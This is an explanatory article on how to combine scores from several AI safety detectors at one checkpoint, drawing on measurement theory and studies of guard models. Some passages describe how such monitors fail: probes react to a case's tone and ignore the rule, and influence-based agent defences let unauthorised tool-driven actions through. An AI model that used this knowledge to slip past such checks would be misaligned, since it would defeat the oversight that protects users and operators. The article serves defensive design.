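# How to combine several safety detectors at one checkpoint when their scores are not comparable

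## What does a checkpoint with several detectors have to decide?

A safety checkpoint is a point in an AI system where software decides whether a request, a response or an action goes ahead. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents put checkpoints before the model, after it, and before the tools an agent can use, such as a mailbox or a database. A detector is any component that examines the content at a checkpoint and reports a result. Each detector looks for its own target event, such as a jailbreak attempt (a message written to get a model to drop its safety rules), abusive language or a leaked password. Operators use several detectors because a classifier trained on abuse can't be relied on to detect passwords, and sometimes because they want a second check for the same danger.

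The checkpoint has to combine the results from all its detectors into a single decision: allow the content, redact part of it, send it to a human reviewer, or block it.

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at IBM. Its detectors run in parallel, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. A central service gathers the findings, and a "Policy Manager" then acts on them, for instance by masking a passage or issuing a warning. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies place between their applications and the models they call, lists dozens of detectors from different vendors that operators can attach there. The vendors built these detectors separately, and their results need not resemble one another.

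### What detectors report

The most familiar output is a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, gives scores for a single frame of a war film: 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and tiny values for most of the other eleven categories. OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content of that category. The service also returns a true-or-false flag for each category, but OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

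Other detectors report a logit, a raw number with no upper or lower limit. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means even odds and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one, but only if training has calibrated the detector. Activation probes, which typically produce logits, are small classifiers that multiply each value in a model's internal state, as it processes a text, by a learned weight and add up the results. Some detectors built on language models also use logits. *Guardrails*, the catalogue of Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, includes a classifier that checks a prompt against a policy using the raw numbers a language model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

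A severity grade, by contrast, is a position on an ordered scale. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines eight levels, 0 to 7, for text about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. "I hate cats" is a 0 for hate, while direct insults and slurs against an identity group are a 4. On request, the service merges neighbouring levels and returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, so a text at level 3 is returned as a 2. A higher grade means more severe content, but the definitions don't establish that the step from 2 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 6.

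Ratings by a language model look similar, but their meaning is even less fixed. *Prompt & Content Catalog*, which collects the instructions that Mozilla.ai's library sends to such models, includes a prompt for a judge called CompassJudger. Under this prompt, the judge writes a brief justification and then gives an integer from 1 to 10. The operator supplies the criteria and rubric, so the meaning of a 7 depends on them.

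Many detectors don't report a number. IBM's classification detectors return the most probable class label for a sentence or paragraph. Others return a single word, such as VIOLATION or SAFE. *WildGuard*, the library's page on the detector of that name, lists three yes-or-no signals from one pass over a conversation: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. A "yes" to the second is little reason for alarm. DeLuca and colleagues point out that purely binary output also gives an operator no threshold to adjust.

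IBM's extractors mark spans of text. Each result is a list of pairs, a portion of the original text and a type, and the types cover 13 kinds of personal information. A span is useful for redaction, because it locates the part to remove, whereas a score of 0.9 for the whole message does not. Pattern matchers are simpler. Misiura, Xu and Dahlem (2025), in *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator*, describe Red Hat's software, which runs trained classifiers beside regular expressions, written patterns that match strings of a fixed form such as credit card numbers or email addresses. The pattern matches or it doesn't. (A match can still be wrong: a 16-digit order number may look just like a card number.)

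Finally, a detector can fail to produce a result because it times out, its server returns an error, or it abstains. OpenAI advises developers to check for this before they read any scores, because the field that should hold the scores may hold an error instead. Software can easily confuse an indeterminate result with a low score. For example, several of OpenAI's categories cover text only, and the service returns 0 for them when a developer submits an image with no text, even though it hasn't checked the image for those categories. Operators also have to choose what happens to a request when a detector fails. In WSO2's gateway, which can call Microsoft's service, a failed call returns an error by default, but operators can turn on a setting that lets the request continue.

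Even the direction of the scale varies. LiteLLM's judge gives good content a high score, so the gateway blocks when the score falls *below* the threshold. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai test on 60 humanitarian scenarios, used one detector that scored from 1 to 5, another from 0 to 4, and a third that returned TRUE or FALSE. In all three, the high or TRUE end meant compliance. Confusing the direction can reverse a verdict. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building agents, warns that this can happen in its software, where a check should return True for "allow". The software currently treats any non-empty label as true, so a classifier that returns the word "unsafe" lets the content through.

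Developers can simplify this by giving every detector the same result format. *Types*, another page of the Mozilla.ai documentation, defines one record for all detectors in the library, with fields for validity, score, categories, spans and action, so developers can swap one detector for another without writing new code. The shared format also makes it easy to compare scores directly, even though different detectors produce them in very different ways.

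### How sure, and how bad

Two of the outputs above, the confidence score and severity, measure different things. The confidence score is about whether the target event is present, while severity is about how bad the content would be if the detector is right. It can be obvious that a text contains a mild insult, and unclear whether another contains working instructions for a weapon, which would be much more serious.

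According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filters for its Gemini models give every response two separate scores between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for its severity. A sample response that the filter blocked as dangerous content scored 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity, which are "high" and "medium" on Google's scale. An operator would block that response if they wanted to stop anything that is clearly dangerous content, but not if they wanted to stop only the most severe content.

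The choice affects what gets blocked in Google's own product. Through the programming interface, an operator can have the filter use both the probability and severity scores. At the "block only high" setting, which requires the strongest evidence to block, the filter then blocks a response if either score is high. The web console uses only probability, so it would let through a response with low probability and high severity that the filter using both scores would block.

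*Managing confidence scores and severity levels*, a training lesson from the moderation software company Stream, describes one scale for text and another for images and video. Text gets a severity from Low to Critical, and an administrator maps each level to an action. Images and video get a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the administrator sets a cut-off. An image at 90 and a text at "High" might appear next to each other in a moderator's queue, but their scores can't be ranked against each other. Microsoft also mixes output types within a single filter, which uses four-level severity models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and yes-or-no classifiers for jailbreak risk.

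### Thresholds, error rates and base rates

A threshold turns a score into a detector's own verdict. The detector fires only if the score is at or above the threshold. The sample configuration in the article by Misiura and colleagues sets a threshold of 0.5 for a detector of hateful and profane text. Microsoft blocks text at medium severity and above by default, while WSO2's starting thresholds on Microsoft's 0-to-7 scale are 3 for self-harm, 4 for hate and violence, and 5 for sexual content. These numbers reflect a choice about how much risk and how much nuisance an operator will accept. They can also become outdated when a detector changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and notes that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

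Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of items containing the target event that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. When they fall, fewer harmless users are refused, but more target events go undetected. Stream recommends starting with a threshold of at least 95 out of 100 for automatic blocking, and a lower one when the system only flags an image.

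The chance that an alarm is right depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that contains the target event. Suppose a detector catches 80% of jailbreaks and falsely fires on 1% of harmless requests. If one request in ten is a jailbreak, then out of 1,000,000 requests the detector catches 80,000 jailbreaks and raises 9,000 false alarms, so about 90% of its alarms are right. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, the same detector at the same threshold catches 800 jailbreaks and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are right.

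Base rates also make published accuracy figures harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, measured on public data when the model came out in September 2024. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measure summarises, over all thresholds, the trade-off between the share of alarms that are right and the share of real cases caught. It depends on the base rate, because a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of positive examples in the test set. Part of the gap between the two categories may therefore come from how rare threatening harassment was in the test data. Even so, one product can't be assumed to perform equally well in all its categories.

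### One message, five detectors

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a company runs a chatbot behind one checkpoint with five detectors. A is a jailbreak classifier, and B is an activation probe trained to detect the same jailbreaks. C is a toxicity model, which scores abusive and foul language. D grades severity. E matches secret keys, the long strings that give a program access to an account.

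A user asks the chatbot to play a foul-mouthed pirate who never refuses an order. The detectors report the following:

| Detector | Looks for | Scale | Threshold | This message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jailbreaks | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Fires |
| B | The same jailbreaks | Logit | 1.5 | 1.2 | Silent |
| C | Toxic language | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Silent |
| D | Severity of harm | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 | Silent |
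| E | Secret keys | Yes or no | A match | No match | Silent |

The company handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks and 999,000 are harmless. At the thresholds in the table, each of the five detectors flags 1% of the harmless requests, or 9,990 false alarms a day. A catches 80% of the jailbreaks, or 800, and B catches 70%, or 700.

Only A flags the pirate message. If the checkpoint blocked every message that A flags, it would stop 800 jailbreaks a day and turn away 9,990 people who meant no harm, about twelve and a half for each jailbreak stopped. A's alarm alone raises the chance of a jailbreak from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13 or 14, so the message is still probably harmless.

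Counting votes, four silent against one firing, is a poor way to decide whether to let the pirate message through, because three of the silent detectors don't measure whether a message is a jailbreak. E's silence means that the message contains no secret key, which has almost no bearing on whether it is a jailbreak. C stays silent at 0.80, the same score as A's, because its score is for bad language and comes from a model with its own scale. D's 2 is a grade of how harmful the message is, not of how likely it is to be a jailbreak. B does look for jailbreaks, so its silence is some evidence that the message isn't one, but its 1.2 is not far under its threshold and it misses 300 jailbreaks a day. How much B's silence counts also depends on whether B tends to miss the same jailbreaks as A. Averaging 0.80, 1.2, 0.80 and 2 would give 1.2, which is meaningless because the scores measure different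 things on different scales.

The company has to decide what the checkpoint should do with this message. It could block the message because one detector fired, or send it to a reviewer, though at A's alarm rate that would mean reading 10,790 messages every day. It could also let the message through because B did not fire, or look for a way to convert the scores so that they can be combined.

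## Why does 0.8 from one detector not mean the same as 0.8 from another?

The jailbreak classifier A and the toxicity model C both scored the pirate message 0.80, but only A fired. Equal scores can differ in meaning for three reasons. The detectors may measure the same event on different scales, as A and the activation probe B do with jailbreaks. They may measure different events, as A and C do. Or a score may track something other than what the verdict depends on, in which case it would mislead even if it were the only score at the checkpoint. Converting scores to a common scale helps in the first case, but it can't turn evidence of swearing into evidence of a jailbreak or correct a score that ranks harmless messages above dangerous ones.

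### What a change of scale leaves alone

A detector's scale is partly a matter of convention. B reports a logit of 1.2 for the pirate message, against a threshold of 1.5. Its developers could have passed every logit through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. B would then report 0.77 against a threshold of 0.82. It would rank messages in the same order and fire on the same ones, but its scores would look much more like A's.

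The usual vocabulary for this comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types, according to which changes leave their information intact:

- A nominal scale only names things, so any one-to-one relabelling will do. The class labels that IBM's detectors return are an example.
- An ordinal scale carries order and nothing else, so any strictly increasing function is allowed. Microsoft could rename its severity levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 as 1, 2, 3 and 10 without losing anything.
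- An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences. The allowed changes have the form rx + s with r above 0, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so only multiplication by a positive number is allowed, as from metres to feet.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's argument that people should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate version of the scale they choose. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) gives the corresponding test for statements, which are meaningful if their truth doesn't change when you replace each scale with another acceptable version. "B scored this message higher than that one" passes this test, but "The average of A and B is higher for this message than for that one" fails unless something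 establishes how the two scales relate.

Velleman and Wilkinson dispute the typology in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complaining that its users never dealt with the original criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. At a checkpoint, a score's scale type matters less than what the operator knows about the score. If nobody has compared a detector's scores with labelled examples, the operator can rely on little beyond their order. Once somebody has measured how often messages scored 0.8 are jailbreaks, the number carries more information, and fewer rescalings are harmless.

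### A ranking that flips

Suppose two detectors each report a score between 0 and 1. Item X gets 0.8 from the first and 0.2 from the second, and item Y gets 0.4 and 0.5. The table shows what happens to two common ways of combining the scores when we rescale only the first detector's scores. Neither rescaling changes the order in which the first detector ranks items.

| First detector's scores | X | Y | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Maximum for X | Maximum for Y |
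|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Square root | 0.89, 0.20 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Fourth power | 0.41, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

With the scores as reported, X looks worse than Y by both the mean and the maximum. Taking square roots makes Y look worse by the mean, and taking fourth powers makes Y look worse by the maximum. Fourth powers also reverse the order of X and Y under the minimum and the product. Even halving the first detector's scores, which only changes their unit, makes Y look worse by the mean, at 0.35 to X's 0.30.

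An engineer could cause the same reversal at the company's checkpoint without noticing. The pirate message gets 0.80 from A and a logit of 1.2 from B, while a second message gets 0.30 from A and a logit of 1.9 from B. The raw averages are 1.00 and 1.10, so the second message looks worse. If the engineer first converts B's logits with the logistic function, the averages become 0.78 and 0.58, and the pirate message looks worse, even though only the scale of B's scores has changed.

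Separate thresholds avoid this problem. With a threshold of 0.70 on the first detector in the table and 0.60 on the second, X makes the first detector fire and Y makes neither fire. If we take the square root of the first detector's scores, the equivalent threshold is 0.84, and if we take the fourth power, it is 0.24. In both cases X is still above the threshold and Y is still below it. If we change the scale without converting the threshold, the verdicts can change even where the ranking hasn't.

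### Two models at the same threshold

A detector's cut-off need not be 0.5, even if its scores run from 0 to 1. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported that the moderation service had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. Another user replied that OpenAI doesn't publish the cut-offs and that they aren't 0.50, though this is the user's understanding and not a statement by OpenAI.

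Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how differently two detectors can perform at the same thresholds. They used a language model to generate 1,000 messages in the style of AI agents working together, half of them attacks. Two small language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, then rated every message from 0 to 1 for each of five kinds of attack. Both models received the same instructions, and the threshold was 0.70 for prompt injection (text that tries to override an agent's instructions) and 0.50 for the other four kinds. Gemma caught 419 of the 500 attacks and raised 57 false alarms, while Qwen3 caught 217 and raised 11.

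To test whether Qwen3 really recognised fewer attacks, Gosmar and Dahl split the messages into two halves. On one half, they multiplied all of a model's thresholds by the same factor and chose the factor that gave the best F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. They then applied that factor to the other half. For Qwen3 the best factor was 0.60, which lowers the prompt-injection threshold from 0.70 to 0.42. On the second half, its F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80 and its detection rate from 40% to 69%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma's F1 barely changed, from 0.876 to 0.885, so the gap between the models shrank from 0.31 to 0.09.

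Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in scale, but some of it was real, since Gemma still offered the better trade-off at almost every threshold. The evidence comes from one split of one synthetic collection and two small models, so the factor of 0.60 is not safe to reuse elsewhere. But it does show that comparing detectors at a shared threshold can badly misjudge one of them.

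Gosmar and Dahl also combined each model with two detectors that need less compute. One used four regular expressions to match known attack phrases, and the other looked for behaviour such as bursts of messages and repeated probing. The table gives the counts for 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, with both models at the original thresholds.

| Rule | Gemma 4: attacks caught | Gemma 4: false alarms | Qwen3: attacks caught | Qwen3: false alarms |
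|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any of the three detectors fires | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Patterns and model both fire | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| At least two of the three fire | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Two precise patterns can fire alone; the model decides the rest | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

The any-alarm rule caught no additional attacks with Gemma but added 27 false alarms, while with Qwen3 it caught 59 more attacks and added 47 false alarms. The two rules that require agreement discarded most of the attacks the models had caught, because the patterns matched none of the medium or hard attacks. This is partly due to the test, whose difficulty levels largely correspond to whether an attack contains the phrases the patterns look for.

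Qwen3's thresholds accounted for much of its low detection rate, so the table doesn't show that a cautious model like Qwen3 needs the other detectors. Lowering the thresholds gave a detection rate of 69% with 4.1% false alarms on the held-out half, while adding the other detectors at the original thresholds gave 55% with 11.6% on the full collection. The comparison is rough because the two sets of messages differ. An operator can't tell how much a second detector adds until they have set a sensible threshold for the first.

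### Why no formula can stay neutral

The mean, maximum, minimum and product all failed in the example with X and Y, and any other continuous formula that uses both detectors would fail too. Marichal and Mesiar state the general result. Suppose that each detector's scores convey only order, so that any increasing function may rescale each detector's scores separately. Suppose a continuous function F combines the scores x₁, …, xₙ into one, and no such rescaling may change how two combined scores compare. Then F(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(xₖ) for some single detector k, where g is continuous and either strictly monotonic or constant. The combined ranking therefore depends on only one detector, or every input gets the same combined score. Marichal and Mesiar credit the first proof to Kim, who built on preliminary work by Osborne.

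The argument is short for two detectors and a rule that never lowers the combined score when a detector's score rises. The first detector ranks X above Y, and the second ranks Y above X. Take any other pair of items on which the detectors disagree in the same way, with scores strictly between 0 and 1. Separate rescalings can turn the scores of X and Y into the scores of that pair, because each rescaling only has to preserve one detector's order. So if the rule puts X above Y, it must side with the first detector in every disagreement, however slight the first detector's preference is and however strong the second's. (If the rule ties X and Y, it must tie every such pair, and it ends up tying everything.)

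The second detector can't break ties in the first detector's scores either, so it never affects the ranking. Suppose the first detector gives items A and B equal scores and the second ranks A higher. If A's first score drops by even a tiny amount, the detectors disagree and the rule must rank A below B. But if a continuous rule ranked A above B before the drop, it would still do so after a small enough drop, so it can't rank A above B when their first scores are tied.

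The conditions matter, because each of them leaves a way out:

- Continuity. If the scale has no end points, as with logits, the result holds without continuity. A scale from 0 to 1 that includes both ends is different, because the allowed rescalings leave 0 and 1 where they are. A rule such as "put the item at the top if any detector reports exactly 1, and otherwise follow A" then passes the test. It suits a pattern matcher like E, where a match is a definite result and not a point on a sliding scale.
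- Independent scales. If several scores share one ordinal scale, the same function has to rescale them all. The maximum, the minimum and the median then keep their order. The mean still fails: Marichal and Mesiar compare the pairs (3, 5) and (1, 8), whose means are 4 and 4.5. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7 while 1 and 8 stay put, the means are 5.5 and 4.5. An operator who runs one severity grader three times can take the middle grade, but has no good reason to take the average.
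- Only order. The result assumes that nobody knows anything about a score except how it ranks items. Labelled examples can supply more, and so can a threshold, which marks one point on each scale as the place where the verdict changes.

Under these conditions, any rule that treats two or more detectors alike fails, because it can't favour one detector and so must give the same result whatever the scores are.

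Economists met the same difficulty when combining people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings of at least three options into one consistent social ranking. Arrow required a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this framework assumes preferences are ordinal and can't be compared between people, so saying that one person prefers x more strongly than another prefers y is meaningless.

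In 1970 Amartya Sen generalised the framework by replacing rankings with numerical measures of welfare and asking which comparisons between the numbers are meaningful. They might be comparisons of different people's levels of welfare, of their gains and losses, or of a single person's welfare with a zero point. Sen also proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when each person's gains and losses are measured on an interval scale, if nothing connects one person's scale with another's. The same is true of detectors, as the halved scores showed. An operator who knows that a step from 0.2 to 0.4 on A equals a step from 0.4 to 0.6 on A still can't tell how big either step is on B. A threshold for each detector works like Sen's zero point, because the checkpoint only has to check whether each score is above or below its own detector's threshold.

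Another way out is to drop Arrow's requirement about pairs. The Borda count, a voting method, gives each option points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with fifteen voters and four options, x loses to z by 51 points to 52. One voter then reorders the other options while still preferring x to z, and x wins by 52 to 51. If a checkpoint added up each message's ranks within the day's traffic, the result for one message could likewise depend on which others arrived that day. Ranking every message against a fixed reference set removes that dependence.

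### Equal probabilities of different events

Suppose the company put A and C on a common scale, so that 0.80 from either meant an 80% chance of its target event. (A's 0.80 doesn't mean that now, since most of the messages A flags are harmless.) A message scored 0.80 by both would then be as likely to contain foul language as to be a jailbreak. The scores would be comparable but wouldn't justify the same verdict, because the company may be willing to let its chatbot swear but not to let anyone disable its safety rules. The maximum of the two scores would be the probability of the likelier event, even if that event is one the company tolerates.

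Severity grades raise the same issue. WSO2's starting thresholds differ between categories, even though Microsoft grades them all on one scale. The operator has to decide how much each event matters, because data about the detectors can't settle that.

Users of a score also need to know which event it refers to, and a detector's own label isn't always reliable. In the test by Gosmar and Dahl, Gemma caught 44 of the 50 identity attacks but labelled only 8 of the 50 as identity attacks and most of the others as prompt injection. This mislabelling is harmless if the system blocks every attack in the same way, but it matters if the system revokes an agent's credentials for one kind of attack and quarantines the agent for another.

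### Scores that track the wrong thing

A detector with a sensible scale can still measure something other than what its name suggests. The behavioural check in the Sentinel Agents study, for example, looks for repetition and ignores content, so it can't distinguish a patient user from an attacker who keeps probing. On a separate set of 100 longer conversations, it flagged 40 of the 50 adversarial ones, but also all 25 of the harmless ones in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl recommend using its output as a signal for another component, not as a verdict.

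Standard accuracy figures can hide this kind of error. AUROC, one of the most common, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no rescaling affects it and it passes the test of meaningfulness. But it doesn't show why the violations rank higher.

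Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* for detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule. In one of their examples, a company kept personal data for 400 days when the rule required deletion within 90. Their activation probe scored each new case by its position along the direction between a model's average internal state on compliant texts and its average on violating ones. Across 20 regulatory domains, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.952.

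They then refitted the probe with the rule deleted, shuffled, or replaced by one from an unrelated domain, and the AUROC was 0.955 each time. When they kept the rule and removed the case, it fell to 0.563. So the probe had learned to recognise cases that sound like violations, regardless of the rule. Tone alone is a strong predictor on this benchmark, where a direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews reached an average of 0.914.

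The benchmark may have been at fault, because a detector could do well on it without reading the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a second test from 200 templates. Each template has two rules and two cases, and each case breaks one rule and complies with the other, so neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to predict the answer. The original probe and the guard models they tried scored between 0.50 and 0.54. A probe trained on these cases reached 0.67 at best. One of the guard models, Latent Policy Guard, takes the rule as an input. In a further experiment, it correctly cited the position of the governing clause at least 91% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the clause for its permissive opposite, the model's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

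The task can be done, since one language model scored 0.849 on it when it could reason step by step. The same model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 templates with one prompt.

In the same study, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 on the original benchmark but an F1 of only 0.158 at the threshold it shipped with. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804. A new threshold can correct for the scale of the scores, but it can't make Qwen3Guard apply a particular policy, because the model never receives one. If a company attached different policies to two copies of such a detector, it would get nearly the same score from both and might mistake that for independent agreement.

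Influence scores have a similar weakness. Some defences for AI agents estimate which part of the context drove a proposed action, and treat strong influence from outside content as a sign of attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that legitimate work often depends on outside content too. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. If text returned by a tool redirects the money to Mallory, outside content has again influenced the action, but the user never authorised it.

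One test used 24 matched cases to separate the effect of a value's source on the detector's score from the effect of authorisation. In each case, the user's permission, the action and its effect stayed the same, and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. This harmless change moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 points when the score was computed with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Unauthorised versions of the actions scored closer to "attack" than the authorised versions that relied on a tool, by an average of 0.53 points with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The score therefore contains real evidence of attack, but on average the harmless change moved it further than the loss of authorisation did. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

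A threshold on this score catches few attacks unless it also stops legitimate work. When set to flag no authorised actions, it caught 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. Calibration wouldn't help, because an increasing transformation doesn't change how much the two groups overlap. The score lacks information about what the user authorised, which has to come from another source. Ahad and colleagues constructed their cases by hand and rebuilt the score from a published description because the original code wasn't available, so these rates may not hold for deployed systems.

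AttriGuard is a defence that uses a related signal to decide which actions need a closer look. It reruns the agent with the influence of outside content weakened, and automatically allows any action that the rerun reproduces exactly. The closer look blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of the unauthorised actions had already passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36% of the unauthorised actions and 47% of the authorised ones, a difference small enough to be chance in a study of 24 cases.

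## Which conversions give different scores a shared meaning?

A conversion replaces a detector's score with a number that means the same thing for every detector. Some conversions need only past scores, but they make very little comparable. Others need labelled examples, or a decision about how much harm each event does. The table lists the main conversions from weakest to strongest.

| Conversion | What the operator needs | What equal values have in common |
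|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Nothing | The label |
| Min-max scaling | Lowest and highest scores | Position within the range |
| Z-score or tanh scaling | Mean and spread of past scores | Distance from the average |
| Benign p-value | Scores of known harmless items | How rarely harmless items score this high |
| Calibrated probability | Labelled items with and without the target event | Chance of each detector's own event, at one base rate |
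| Likelihood ratio | The same labelled items | Strength of the evidence for an event |
| Expected cost | A probability and a judgement of harm | Expected damage |

### Range, centre and spread

Alirion's *Content Moderation (Azure AI Content Safety)* describes a guardrail for AI agents that calls Microsoft's service and converts its severity grades to a scale from 0 to 10. Grade 0 becomes 0–2, grade 2 becomes 3–4, grade 4 becomes 5–6 and grade 6 becomes 8–10. Microsoft still supplies only four grades, so a threshold on the new scale can separate them in only three places. Alirion's suggested thresholds of 3, 5 and 7 correspond to Microsoft's 2, 4 and 6. Moving the threshold from 7 to 8 changes nothing, because no grade maps to 7. A 5 on the new scale is also no easier to compare with A's 0.80 than the original 4 was.

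Min-max scaling stretches or shrinks a detector's scores to fill the range from 0 to 1:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

Suppose B's logits have so far run from −6 to 4. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 turns the pirate message's 1.2 into 0.72 and B's threshold of 1.5 into 0.75. A's scores already run from 0 to 1, so they don't change. A's 0.80 and B's 0.72 are now on the same range but still have no shared meaning. If one strange message then scores 14 on B, the pirate message's 1.2 becomes 0.36.

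Biometrics engineers have long dealt with this problem because they combine scores from face, fingerprint and other matchers made by different vendors. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues, 2010) points out that scaling every matcher's scores to a similar range ignores how accurate each matcher is. If a system then gives the scaled scores equal weight, its least accurate matchers cause wrong decisions more often.

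A z-score measures how far a score lies from the average of past scores, in standard deviations:

z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

Tanh scaling squeezes the z-score into the range from 0 to 1, commonly with the formula ½(tanh(0.01z) + 1). This reduces the effect of extreme scores on later calculations. For example, a score ten standard deviations above average becomes 0.55. Neither the z-score nor tanh scaling needs labels, but both depend on which past scores the operator uses. If those scores include a wave of attacks, the mean and spread rise, and the next attack looks more ordinary.

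The same z-score can mean very different false-alarm rates for different detectors, because their scores can have the same mean and spread but distributions with different shapes. If a detector's scores for harmless messages follow a bell curve, about 1 in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the mean. If they follow an exponential curve, with most scores low and a long tail of high ones, about 1 in 55 is. On the company's 999,000 harmless messages a day, a threshold of z = 3 would give about 1,350 false alarms with the bell curve and 18,300 with the exponential curve.

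A common scale also can't correct a detector that ranks items backwards. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors of unfamiliar images. One had an AUROC of 0.88 on natural images but 0.30 on images of tissue samples, where it usually rated familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar tissue. Combining all nine without weights gave an AUROC of 0.69 on the tissue images. Using labelled examples to weight each detector by its accuracy, and to exclude those at or below chance, raised this to 0.79.

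### The benign p-value

The benign p-value compares a new score with the scores of items that the operator knows to be harmless. With n such reference items,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

A low value means that the detector rarely gives harmless items a score this high. The added ones count the new item itself, so p never reaches 0. Suppose the company runs its five detectors on 999 harmless messages and then on the pirate message:

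| Detector | Score | Harmless messages scoring at least as high | Benign p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (jailbreaks) | 0.80 | 5 | 0.006 |
| B (jailbreaks) | 1.2 | 14 | 0.015 |
| C (toxic language) | 0.80 | 29 | 0.030 |
| D (severity) | 2 | 79 | 0.080 |
| E (secret keys) | No match | 999 | 1.000 |

The two scores of 0.80 convert to different values, and B's result is nearly as unusual as A's. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these values, because the formula uses only the order of each detector's scores.

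Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) state this formula's guarantee in *ConformalGuard*. Suppose a new message is harmless and comes from the same source as the 999 reference messages, so that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely (statisticians call such scores exchangeable). The new message gets a p-value of 0.01 or less only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a 1 in 100 chance. Ties can only raise the p-value. So if the company blocks messages with p-values of 0.01 or less, it blocks at most 1% of harmless messages on average, whichever detector it uses.

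The guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets that the company might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate from any one small set can miss the target. When Bista and colleagues used only 100 legitimate emails for a 1% target, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. The smallest value the formula can produce with n reference items is 1/(n + 1), so an operator with fewer than 99 items could never block anything at the 1% level.

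An operator cannot infer from equal p-values how many attacks each detector catches. Bista and colleagues tested three models as detectors of phishing and spam: a small BERT model they had trained for the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted for a probability. With the p-value threshold at 0.01, all three had false-alarm rates below 1%. BERT caught 99.5% of the unwanted emails, Claude 87.5% and GPT-4o 56.4%.

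GPT-4o did badly partly because it used only ten different scores, so its false-alarm rate jumped from 0.1% at one threshold to 1.5% at the next. Bista and colleagues then let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three of them for each email. This produced 105 different scores and raised the detection rate to 73% with 0.5% false alarms. With only one random answer per email, the detection rate was 28.5%.

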